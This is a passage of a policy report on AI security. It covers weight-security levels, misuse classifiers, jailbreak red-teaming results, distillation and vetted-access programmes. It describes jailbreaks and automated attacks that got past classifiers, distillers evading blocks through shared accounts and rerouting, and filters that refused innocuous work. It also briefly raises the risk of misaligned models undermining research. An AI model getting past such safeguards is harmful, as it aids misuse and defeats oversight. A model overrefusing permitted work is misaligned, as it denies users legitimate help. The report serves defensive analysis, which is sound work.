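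Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But the company acknowledged in its own August risk report that its current safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer can stop these attackers either.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Comparing this with the 2026 figures suggests that they gained perhaps one level in a year and a half. The comparison is rough, because Thiergart's estimate was informal and the 2026 figures come from anonymous sources.

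Attackers improved over the same period. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes are among RAND's SL2 measures, so in one sense the safeguard worked. But RAND's feasibility scores describe what each class of attacker could do in 2024. If AI gives small groups skills that once required a large organisation, a company has to keep adding measures to stay at the same security level.

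### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to adopt SL5, the highest security level, quickly if they ever decide they need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets out the preparations that take years to arrange, with the goal of keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A laboratory that had made these preparations should be able to activate the full level within six months of choosing to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the target as three to six months.

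The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for laboratories whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. The task force expects that, at that stage, a model's economic value will come more from research inside the company than from serving customers.

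This expectation matters because the SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Developers would train, study and use their models inside it, but customers could not reach those models over the internet. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory could keep serving models to users at SL5. If it could not, a company that moved its best model into the network would lose the income from selling access to that model.

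Within the network, the weights are stored in weight enclaves, each confined to a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run in these enclaves. Research experiments, including those the models design, run elsewhere in the network.

The last line of defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which should hold even if every other measure fails. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days, while the same connection could carry roughly 125,000 characters of text every second. These figures are illustrative, since the draft doesn't specify a limit. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, so it would protect a small model less.

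RAND's experts had strongly disagreed about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The draft describes one serious drawback. A company that trains a single model across several sites has to move huge amounts of data between them, and under the limit most of it would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this kind of training may be infeasible.

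The buildings would follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. They would have almost no windows, shielding against radio leaks, and interlocking double doors at every entrance. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The AI chips would have to keep their memory inaccessible to the computers around them, even if an attacker controlled those computers. Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on the computer's main processor.

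### What to start now and what can wait

The draft begins with buildings, chips and staff because a laboratory cannot add them at short notice. Engineers have to design security features into a chip before it is manufactured, so a customer who asks too late must wait for a later design. Shielding is easiest to include during construction. A company also needs time to set up a vetting system and vet its most trusted employees.

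Thiergart and colleagues do not list the steps that can wait, but many of their rules for daily work look quick to impose once the slow parts are in place.

| Area | Start early | Leave until SL5 is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Choose sites and build in the shielding | Cut off outside connections |
| Chips | Agree security features with the manufacturers | Move the most dangerous models onto the new chips |
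| Staff | Set up vetting and an insider-threat programme | Enforce escorts and the two-person rule |
| Data | Fund research on detecting poisoned data | Hold all incoming data in isolation until it passes screening |

If this division is right, the early steps mainly cost money, and most of the disruption to researchers comes only after the company activates SL5, the highest level. A company that never needs SL5 would avoid that disruption.

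The task force argues for starting now because the warning may come too late. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5.

Starting early does not guarantee that SL5 will work when a company needs it. The draft leaves open whether private firms can vet staff well enough without government powers, and whether suitable chips will be available in time. No one yet knows how to reliably detect poisoned data planted by a sophisticated attacker. Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and that certification may provide little assurance. The option formula assumes that the finished safeguard prevents a known amount of damage, and each of these doubts reduces how much damage a buyer should expect it to prevent.

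### What NIST's draft leaves out

The US government has begun to write its own guidance on security in AI data centres. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial draft, SP 800-239, and took comments until September 25, 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but earlier NIST documents have ended up as requirements in government contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein points out this precedent in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), though it has an interest in stressing the draft's importance because it helps clients respond to NIST.

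NIST's draft covers the computing environment, including who can log in, how the system stores data and how to verify the hardware. A related initiative covers buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. These are largely the slow-to-change areas that the SL5 Standard puts first. A company could follow NIST's draft closely and make its current systems safer without shortening the time it would need to reach SL5.

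### The cost in money and in work

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, in a piece published by IFP. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the government and run by partnerships with private companies, would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure appears to cover whole data centres, whose computing power would be valuable even if no hazard appeared, so the extra cost of the security is presumably smaller.

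The proposal would begin with small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers could test their designs there, and in an emergency the sites could house a model found to be dangerous after training. The buildings and chips could make up most of the cost of SL5, which makes it less attractive to pay for the slow parts first. A pilot makes financial sense because it provides some of the knowledge, and a little of the capacity, for much less money.

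The loss of productivity is harder to estimate. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as American intelligence programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government clearances take too long for the industry, and many of its engineers are not US citizens. Few engineers would move to a remote desert site. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of the costs and benefits of the strictest measures. None of this gives companies a figure they could budget for, so claims that SL5 is cheap or ruinous are still guesses.

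### What weight security cannot stop

Weight security doesn't prevent misuse by paying customers, which requires monitoring, and it protects research ideas less than the weights themselves. Many more employees need to know a model's architecture than need direct access to its weights, and an engineer can leak the main points from memory. Some of the most valuable secrets are only a few lines of code, as Thiergart notes, so even a very tight limit on outgoing data would let them through. Thiergart also cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

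A discovery made with AI can be as sensitive as the model used to make it. Faisal reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption systems. Someone who stole a written description of those findings might be able to use them without having the weights.

Competitors can also imitate a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, making their own development significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies have an interest in defending American industry, and distillation is also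 a legitimate research technique, but they describe the companies evading detection and blocks by sharing subscriptions among teams, sending requests through intermediaries and switching routes when an American firm blocked one.

RAND counts distillation among its 38 methods, and its SL3 measures include a limit on the number of questions per account. An attacker can get around that limit by spreading the questions over many accounts. Developers therefore have to spot patterns across accounts, which is closer to misuse monitoring than to guarding a data centre.

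### When a similar model is free to download

RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them. Guarding a secret model's weights also loses most of its value when someone else releases an open-weight model with similar abilities, because people who want those abilities can download that model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months.

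The shorter this lag, the less harm weight security can prevent. Suppose that without good security, thieves would copy a model two months after its training ended. If an equally capable open-weight model appears 12 months after training, security prevents 10 months of misuse. If it appears after six months, security prevents four, and if it appears after three, only one. Halving the lag from 12 months to six cuts the benefit by 60%, because the two months before the theft stay the same, but it does not lower the price of the security.

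That calculation covers only one model. A company that keeps training better models always has a new one worth stealing, and it may use that model internally for months before the public knows about it. Even a short head start could matter a lot if the model can speed up AI research. An open-weight model with similar general abilities may also lack a particular dangerous capability, for instance because its developer left certain biology data out of its training.

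The risk of sabotage is a separate reason for strong security, whatever the lag and even if a stolen copy would be worth little. Thiergart argues that if China catches up with the United States, each side will have more reason to damage the other's models, and a laboratory that loses weeks or months at a critical moment might never recover. But this is mainly a concern about competition between states, so it gives a company less reason to pay for security if it doubts that AI research is about to accelerate.

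Distillation probably shortens the lag, since several of the companies the US agencies named also release open-weight models. If a developer spends heavily on guarding its weights but does little about distillation, the weights could soon be hardly worth stealing.

### Which levels a company would not regret

SL1 and SL2 are probably no-regret for any company that keeps a valuable model secret. They are mostly good general security, which also protects customer data and trade secrets. RAND's experts largely agreed on what the two levels should include. A company that plans to publish its weights has less to gain, although it may still have other secrets to protect.

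SL3 is low-regret for a leading developer because criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees would threaten its secrets even if the model had no dangerous abilities. But the restrictions on access slow some work, and for a company of 30 people, like the one in Painter's account, they could cost more than the secrets are worth.

SL4 is more of a bet, because it requires much larger sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and much of the benefit goes to other people. IFP gives the example of a foreign state planting hidden access to use in a war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. State hackers also steal commercial secrets, though, so a company might get some of its money back even without a dangerous model. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government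 should require it.

Investing in full SL5 is a bet that very dangerous capabilities will emerge, above all models that can automate AI research. If they never do, the company will have paid for buildings and procedures that few ordinary businesses would want. Some preparations are much easier to justify. Asking chip manufacturers for better security features early costs little by comparison, and other customers may want the same features. A pilot facility costs more, but governments could pay for it and use it for their own sensitive work. Building at full scale makes sense only for a buyer who thinks such capabilities are fairly likely and expects the leading models to stay well ahead of those anyone can download.

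## Misuse monitoring, and how much of it carries over from one hazard to another

Weight security protects a model from theft, but customers can still misuse it, so developers also monitor how it is used. A monitoring system built to catch people seeking help with biological weapons would be a strong candidate for a no-regret safeguard if it could also catch hackers and fraudsters with little extra work. In practice, some parts of such a system carry over almost unchanged, but developers have to rebuild others for each hazard.

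### The parts of a monitoring system

A large AI service logs messages and the accounts that sent them. A fast program screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier, which can block the answer. Other classifiers go through the logs later, when more time and computing power are available. Staff review the most worrying cases, and the company can ban the customer. The company also pays outsiders to attack the system, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

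| Part | What carries over to a new hazard | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and data retention | Nearly everything | Perhaps a longer retention period, if the misuse is slow |
| Cheap first screen | The method and the software | Training examples |
| Stronger second classifier | The method and the software | Rules, training examples and a threshold for blocking |
| Human review | Tools for handling cases, privacy rules | Specialists who can judge the content |
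| Account action | Nearly everything | A policy on what deserves a ban |
| Outside testing | Contracts and a reward scheme | New test tasks, and testers with the right skills |

An account ban works the same way whether the customer asked about nerve agents or ransomware. Human review carries over less well, because an analyst who recognises malware may not be able to tell a vaccine researcher from someone growing a pathogen to hurt people. It is harder to say how well classifiers carry over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a lot about its classifiers and has now built them for several hazards.

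### Training a filter from written rules

A classifier learns from examples of dangerous and harmless conversations. Real dangerous ones are scarce, especially for a hazard that has not appeared yet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed this by writing rules in ordinary English, which they call a constitution. Their rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes examples of both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers translate and reword these, add known tricks for evading safeguards, and train two classifiers on the results. One reads the customer's question, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

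The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to an attacker.

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. Invited testers, who could earn up to $15,000, spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first, a prototype. Nobody got it to answer all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The team then built a practical version to guard against chemical weapons misuse and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

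Determined people could still beat this kind of filter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge the company ran with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

The chemical-weapons filter was also an early test of reuse, because the prototype's rules had covered CBRN weapons more broadly. Swapping in new rules produced a working filter, but the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the subject. When the team applied the improved method to the original CBRN rules, false alarms affected about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the figure for chemical weapons. Developers therefore cannot assume that a filter for a new hazard will raise as few false alarms as the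 last one.

### Making the filter cheap

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a second version. Its main classifier reads each answer together with the question, which makes disguised material easier to spot. Running that classifier on all traffic would have cost 50% more than the original system, so the team put a cheaper one in front of it. In one design, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much per conversation and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the strong classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost of the pair is

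1/3 + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The cheap classifier can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm at that stage leads only to a second check.

The final design replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation looks. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

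Anthropic says the whole system adds about 1% to the computing required. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the original version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the reward programme for the two-stage design without probes also produced no fully effective universal jailbreak, yet experts outside the programme later found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

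A filter that turns out to be unnecessary now wastes much less computing and refuses far fewer harmless queries. If a developer ran separate filters for five hazards, the original version would add about 119% to computing costs and refuse 1.9% of harmless queries, while the new version would add about 5% and refuse 0.25%. Real filters would vary, as the CBRN rules did, but it is now practical for a developer to guard against several hazards that might never appear.

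### Switching the filters on early

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its safety policy. The policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain CBRN weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not established that it could. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company acted early because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to need practice to get them right.

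More than 100 security controls protected the weights from theft, which helps against every kind of misuse. The filters on customers' conversations were narrower, targeting only CBRN weapons and at first only biological ones. So even a company that was deliberately acting before it had an answer designed its filters around one hazard.

Anthropic also set up several measures that later filters could share. It used slower classifiers to check past conversations and ran a standing reward scheme that paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked customer credentials. It also prepared ways to fix weaknesses, often within one to ten days.

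Anthropic said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. This limited the possible regret, since a filter stops using computing power and annoying customers once the developer turns it off. The decision looks sensible in hindsight, because by June 2026 the company was treating its newest model as having a very similar weapons-related ability and had a year's experience of running the filters.

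### From biology to hacking

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was the public version of a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes cyber safeguards modelled on Constitutional Classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier, and the system uses their combined outputs to decide what to block. Anthropic reused the earlier design but needed a new filter for cyber misuse, which ran alongside the older filters for chemical and biological weapons.

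Researchers built new training data, starting with a set of prohibited cyber conversations and adding variations based on the jailbreaks that worried them most and attacks generated by automated tools. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because large-scale abuse would depend on them.

Anthropic also wrote new rules for hacking. The 2025 rules for biology had sorted requests into prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and a middle group that could be acceptable but was relevant to weapons. The hacking rules split that middle group in two.

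| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
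| Benign | Secure coding, installing updates, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Requests in the high-risk group can look identical whether they come from a security firm or a criminal. Whether a request is acceptable depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which a classifier cannot reliably tell from the conversation. Anthropic also has to revise what it blocks whenever a competitor catches up, because it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find.

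For chemical weapons, testers had tried to extract answers to a list of questions, but for hacking they tried to make the model carry out attacks with many steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said this also required substantial changes to its methods. It found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

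Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its test tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8, which had weaker safeguards. A public contest using Opus 4.8 with protections similar to Fable 5's drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. For the contest, Anthropic could reuse Fable 5's text classifier but had to train a new probe, because a probe depends on a particular model's activations. Parts of a filter can therefore need rebuilding for a new model even when the hazard stays the same.

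Anthropic has not said how much work the existing design saved, but much clearly remained. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch by moving them from other teams. The work outlasted one product, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, lists safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity.

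### The price of a wide safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. A wider safety margin catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent work, and Fable 5's was much wider than any earlier Claude model's. Security researchers noticed immediately. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti complained that the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to write secure code triggered the filter, although Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use.

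Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, which led to the model's withdrawal for nearly three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding and debugging with more false alarms. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, so the new classifier probably kept very little from attackers, though it may have reassured the government.

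Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data, retrained the classifier, and announced the new version in early August. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related interventions by about 85%, although professional researchers in fields such as virology still could not use the model's full abilities. The episode supports the claim that developers can adapt a filter by rewriting its rules, though doing so took several weeks.

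Filters disrupt some users' work much more than others', which averages don't show. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure that a filter intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a microbiologist might run into the filter every day while someone writing advertisements might never notice it. In its own apps, Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so most users still get an answer.

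When real attacks are rare, even a very accurate filter mostly flags harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in a million (an invented figure) is a serious attempt at misuse, and a filter catches 95% of those while flagging 0.05% of harmless conversations. Out of ten million conversations, it would catch nine or ten real attempts and flag about 5,000 harmless ones. A company in anything like this position cannot ban everyone its filter flags, so someone has to look at what else each flagged account has been doing.

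### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

Investigators who study accounts over time can also find harms that no filter covers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*). Much of this would look like ordinary office work to a filter that checks one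 message at a time, but the same reports led investigators to campaigns that nobody had previously linked to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

OpenAI (2025) said that it looks for patterns of behaviour and does not judge exchanges in isolation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, which OpenAI believes were probably run from China, that wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many people sincerely believe this, so a rule against saying it would suppress a legitimate debate. The problem was that the commenters were hiding who they were, which a single comment would not reveal. The same accounts also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which disclosed the operators' security precautions.

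Open-ended investigation carries over between hazards better than any classifier, because investigators can use the same logs and many of the same skills against propaganda, fraud and hacking. But it is slow, and the Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles under false names by the time OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI's reports also cover only the campaigns it caught, so readers can't tell from them what share it misses.

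How much the delay matters depends on the hazard. Anthropic expects an amateur trying to build a biological or chemical weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give investigators time to notice. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help. A ban would then come too late, and only a filter that blocks answers immediately could prevent the harm.

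### What monitoring costs in privacy

Investigators can only find patterns in records that the company has kept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days, for this model and future ones of similar ability. About two months earlier, according to its policy updates, it had finished an internal study of how data retention could improve its safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the purposes of retention as catching new attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and reducing false alarms.

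Those benefits apply to almost any hazard, but the drawbacks of keeping records affect every customer, even if no hazard appears. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have legal duties that limit what a supplier can keep, and hackers can steal stored conversations. Forrester also warns of a link between safety monitoring and possible government access, because a White House order had encouraged companies to share new models with officials before release. That link is weak, since the order concerned models, not customers' conversations. Still, storing conversations makes it possible for a government to demand them.

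Thirty days may also be too short for the slowest misuse. If a weapons project took three months, the company would delete the earliest conversations before the later ones raised suspicion, unless it already had a reason to keep them. Anthropic keeps some records longer. Keeping everyone's records longer would help investigators but expose customers to more risk.

A monitoring system that adapts easily can also serve purposes its customers never expected. Fable 5 launched with classifiers to detect people trying to copy the model's abilities and people building advanced AI systems. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, so it had a commercial interest too. At first, users could not see when the safeguard on AI development was acting. After heavy criticism,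 the company made it visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

### What monitoring cannot see

A developer cannot monitor a stolen copy of its model or an open-weight model on somebody else's computer. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of using its best model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. In June 2026 the company also predicted that others could release models as capable as its own, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months. If that happens, Fable's filters would stop fewer attackers while still inconveniencing as many legitimate users.

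Attackers can also split their work among several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models at different stages, so each company may see only a harmless-looking fragment.

Monitoring for misuse carries over only partly to loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the same detection methods can be used on models that misbehave on their own, and Sharma and colleagues suggest writing rules for this. But a misuse filter checks for dangerous subjects, and a misaligned model could do damage through ordinary-looking software. Anthropic counts monitoring as only a weak protection against its models undermining research at other AI companies, because it can see much less there than in its own offices. A filter on customers' conversations also doesn't cover a developer's internal use of a model, so the developer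 has to monitor that use separately.

### What to build before the hazard is known

Because several filters can use the same logs, software and staff, those shared parts are a better early purchase than any one filter. The earlier formula for a partial build extends to this case. Let F be the cost of the shared parts. For each hazard i, pᵢ is the probability that it appears, vᵢ is the cost of adding a filter after a warning, and Aᵢ is the damage the finished system would prevent. Building the shared parts now is worthwhile when

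F < Σ pᵢ(Aᵢ − vᵢ)

With the figures used earlier (a 10% chance, a finishing cost of 8 and 60 of damage prevented), it is worth spending up to 5.2 on the shared parts if they serve one hazard, and up to 20.8 if they serve four.

This assumes that the developer has time to add a filter after the warning. Judging by Fable 5, a company that already has the shared parts can build a crude filter in time for a launch if it assigns enough staff, but may need another two months to make it reasonably precise. With less warning than that, it may have to block nearly a whole field, as Anthropic did with biology. Drafting rules and test tasks in advance would take little work and could shorten the delay.

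A company that sells access to a model needs accounts, basic logs and a team to handle abuse anyway, to deal with fraud and stolen credentials, so these safeguards are close to no-regret. Keeping every conversation for a month is harder to justify to customers with secrets to protect. A filter for a single hazard is still a bet that the hazard will appear. If it never does, the main loss is now the legitimate work that the filter kept biologists or security engineers from doing, rather than the computing power it used.

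## Releasing models in stages and to vetted users first

A misuse classifier usually has no information about who sent a request, so it blocks security engineers along with criminals. Developers can reduce this problem by finding out more about their customers. Under tiered access, a company gives vetted users capabilities that the general public does not get. In a staged release, vetted users get a new model first, and the company gives others access as its safeguards improve.

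### The parts of an access system

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, first requires applicants to prove their identity, a check that banks call "know your customer". An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and Anthropic decides which of three tiers they qualify for. The middle tier is named after red teams, groups that attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

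| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing code that exploits a flaw | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
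| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks | Organisations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion and election interference, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Criminals might try to steal a vetted customer's account, so the company also sets security conditions. Users of the lowest tier must, at least every seven days, replace the digital keys their software uses to reach the model. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the customer's organisation controls.

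When Fable 5's filters stop a request, a weaker Opus model answers instead, so people without special access still have a model to use. This fallback works in any field where the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, but that is becoming harder to ensure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on a hacking test with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, a model reserved for vetted organisations, scores 61.7%. Generally available models can soon overtake one that once seemed too dangerous to release widely, so they need filters and vetted access too.

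Developers can also give customers a model's results without letting them instruct it directly. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the customer chooses the code and receives a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot tell Mythos to write an attack. This approach suits a narrow, repeated task like scanning, but would be less useful to a scientist whose next question depends on the last answer.

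### Vetting a penetration tester and a biologist

Identity checks, permission levels and the power to withdraw access work much the same way for any kind of misuse. But judging whether an applicant has a good reason for a dangerous request takes knowledge of the relevant field.

Penetration testing firms, which break into clients' systems with permission, can support an application for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These documents would not help decide whether a laboratory should get advice on modifying a virus.

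OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* therefore requires different evidence. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the institution must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who monitors access. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls when it decides whether to offer a less restricted version of its services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. A reviewer who normally assesses penetration testers could check the paperwork, but would need a biologist's help to judge the project.

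OpenAI accepts individuals into its cyber programme but offers its biology programme only to organisations. The difference is defensible because many skilled bug hunters work alone, while legitimate research on dangerous pathogens usually takes place in institutions with safety officers.

In other respects, OpenAI's two programmes have a similar structure. Vetted security teams get fewer refusals from its general model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI recommends for most defensive work. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more permissive and, as IT Brief New Zealand reports, comes with stricter verification and monitoring. Vetted biologists also use the general models and can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, a model for advanced life-science research. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reused the general design of its access system but vets users separately for each field.

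### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first gave the model to a small group that it chose, made up of 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

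Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

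By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in healthcare, water and power. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so a programme with about 200 members reached very few of them.

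On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards, and Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. According to Claims Journal, Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn said the company wanted to release the model for other uses as soon as possible while it kept working on cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic had kept the whole model from the public because of its hacking skills, but the split allowed it to restrict only those skills.

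In October, Anthropic let security teams apply for access to Mythos through the three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest one. Organisations outside the chosen group had waited six months for a standard way to apply.

### How much of the cyber scheme carried over to biology

At the June launch, Anthropic said it would also open a programme for biologists, who would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards still on. The company could offer this because it had built the cyber filters separately from the biology and chemistry ones. Approval in one field does not unlock the other, so a penetration tester with the highest tier of cyber access still faces the biology safeguards.

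Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join "in the coming weeks". On August 27, eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic said it had enrolled its first participants and was working with the US government on the programme. Other biologists still had to wait. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which runs alongside the one for cybersecurity.

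Anthropic reused part of the cyber scheme. It already had a model with separate safeguards for each field, and its data-retention rule covered Mythos users in any field. But it still needed a new programme to vet biologists, and enrolling even the first few took most of the summer. The government's withdrawal of both models in June may have caused some of the delay. Even so, a developer with no access system would probably need longer.

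Early access also reduces the danger less in biology than in cybersecurity. If a defender uses Mythos to find and fix a software flaw, the fix still works when attackers get a similar model. A new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute than a software update, so scientists could do much less with a head start of a few months. In biology, vetting mainly allows useful research to continue while the public version stays restricted.

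### The June withdrawal

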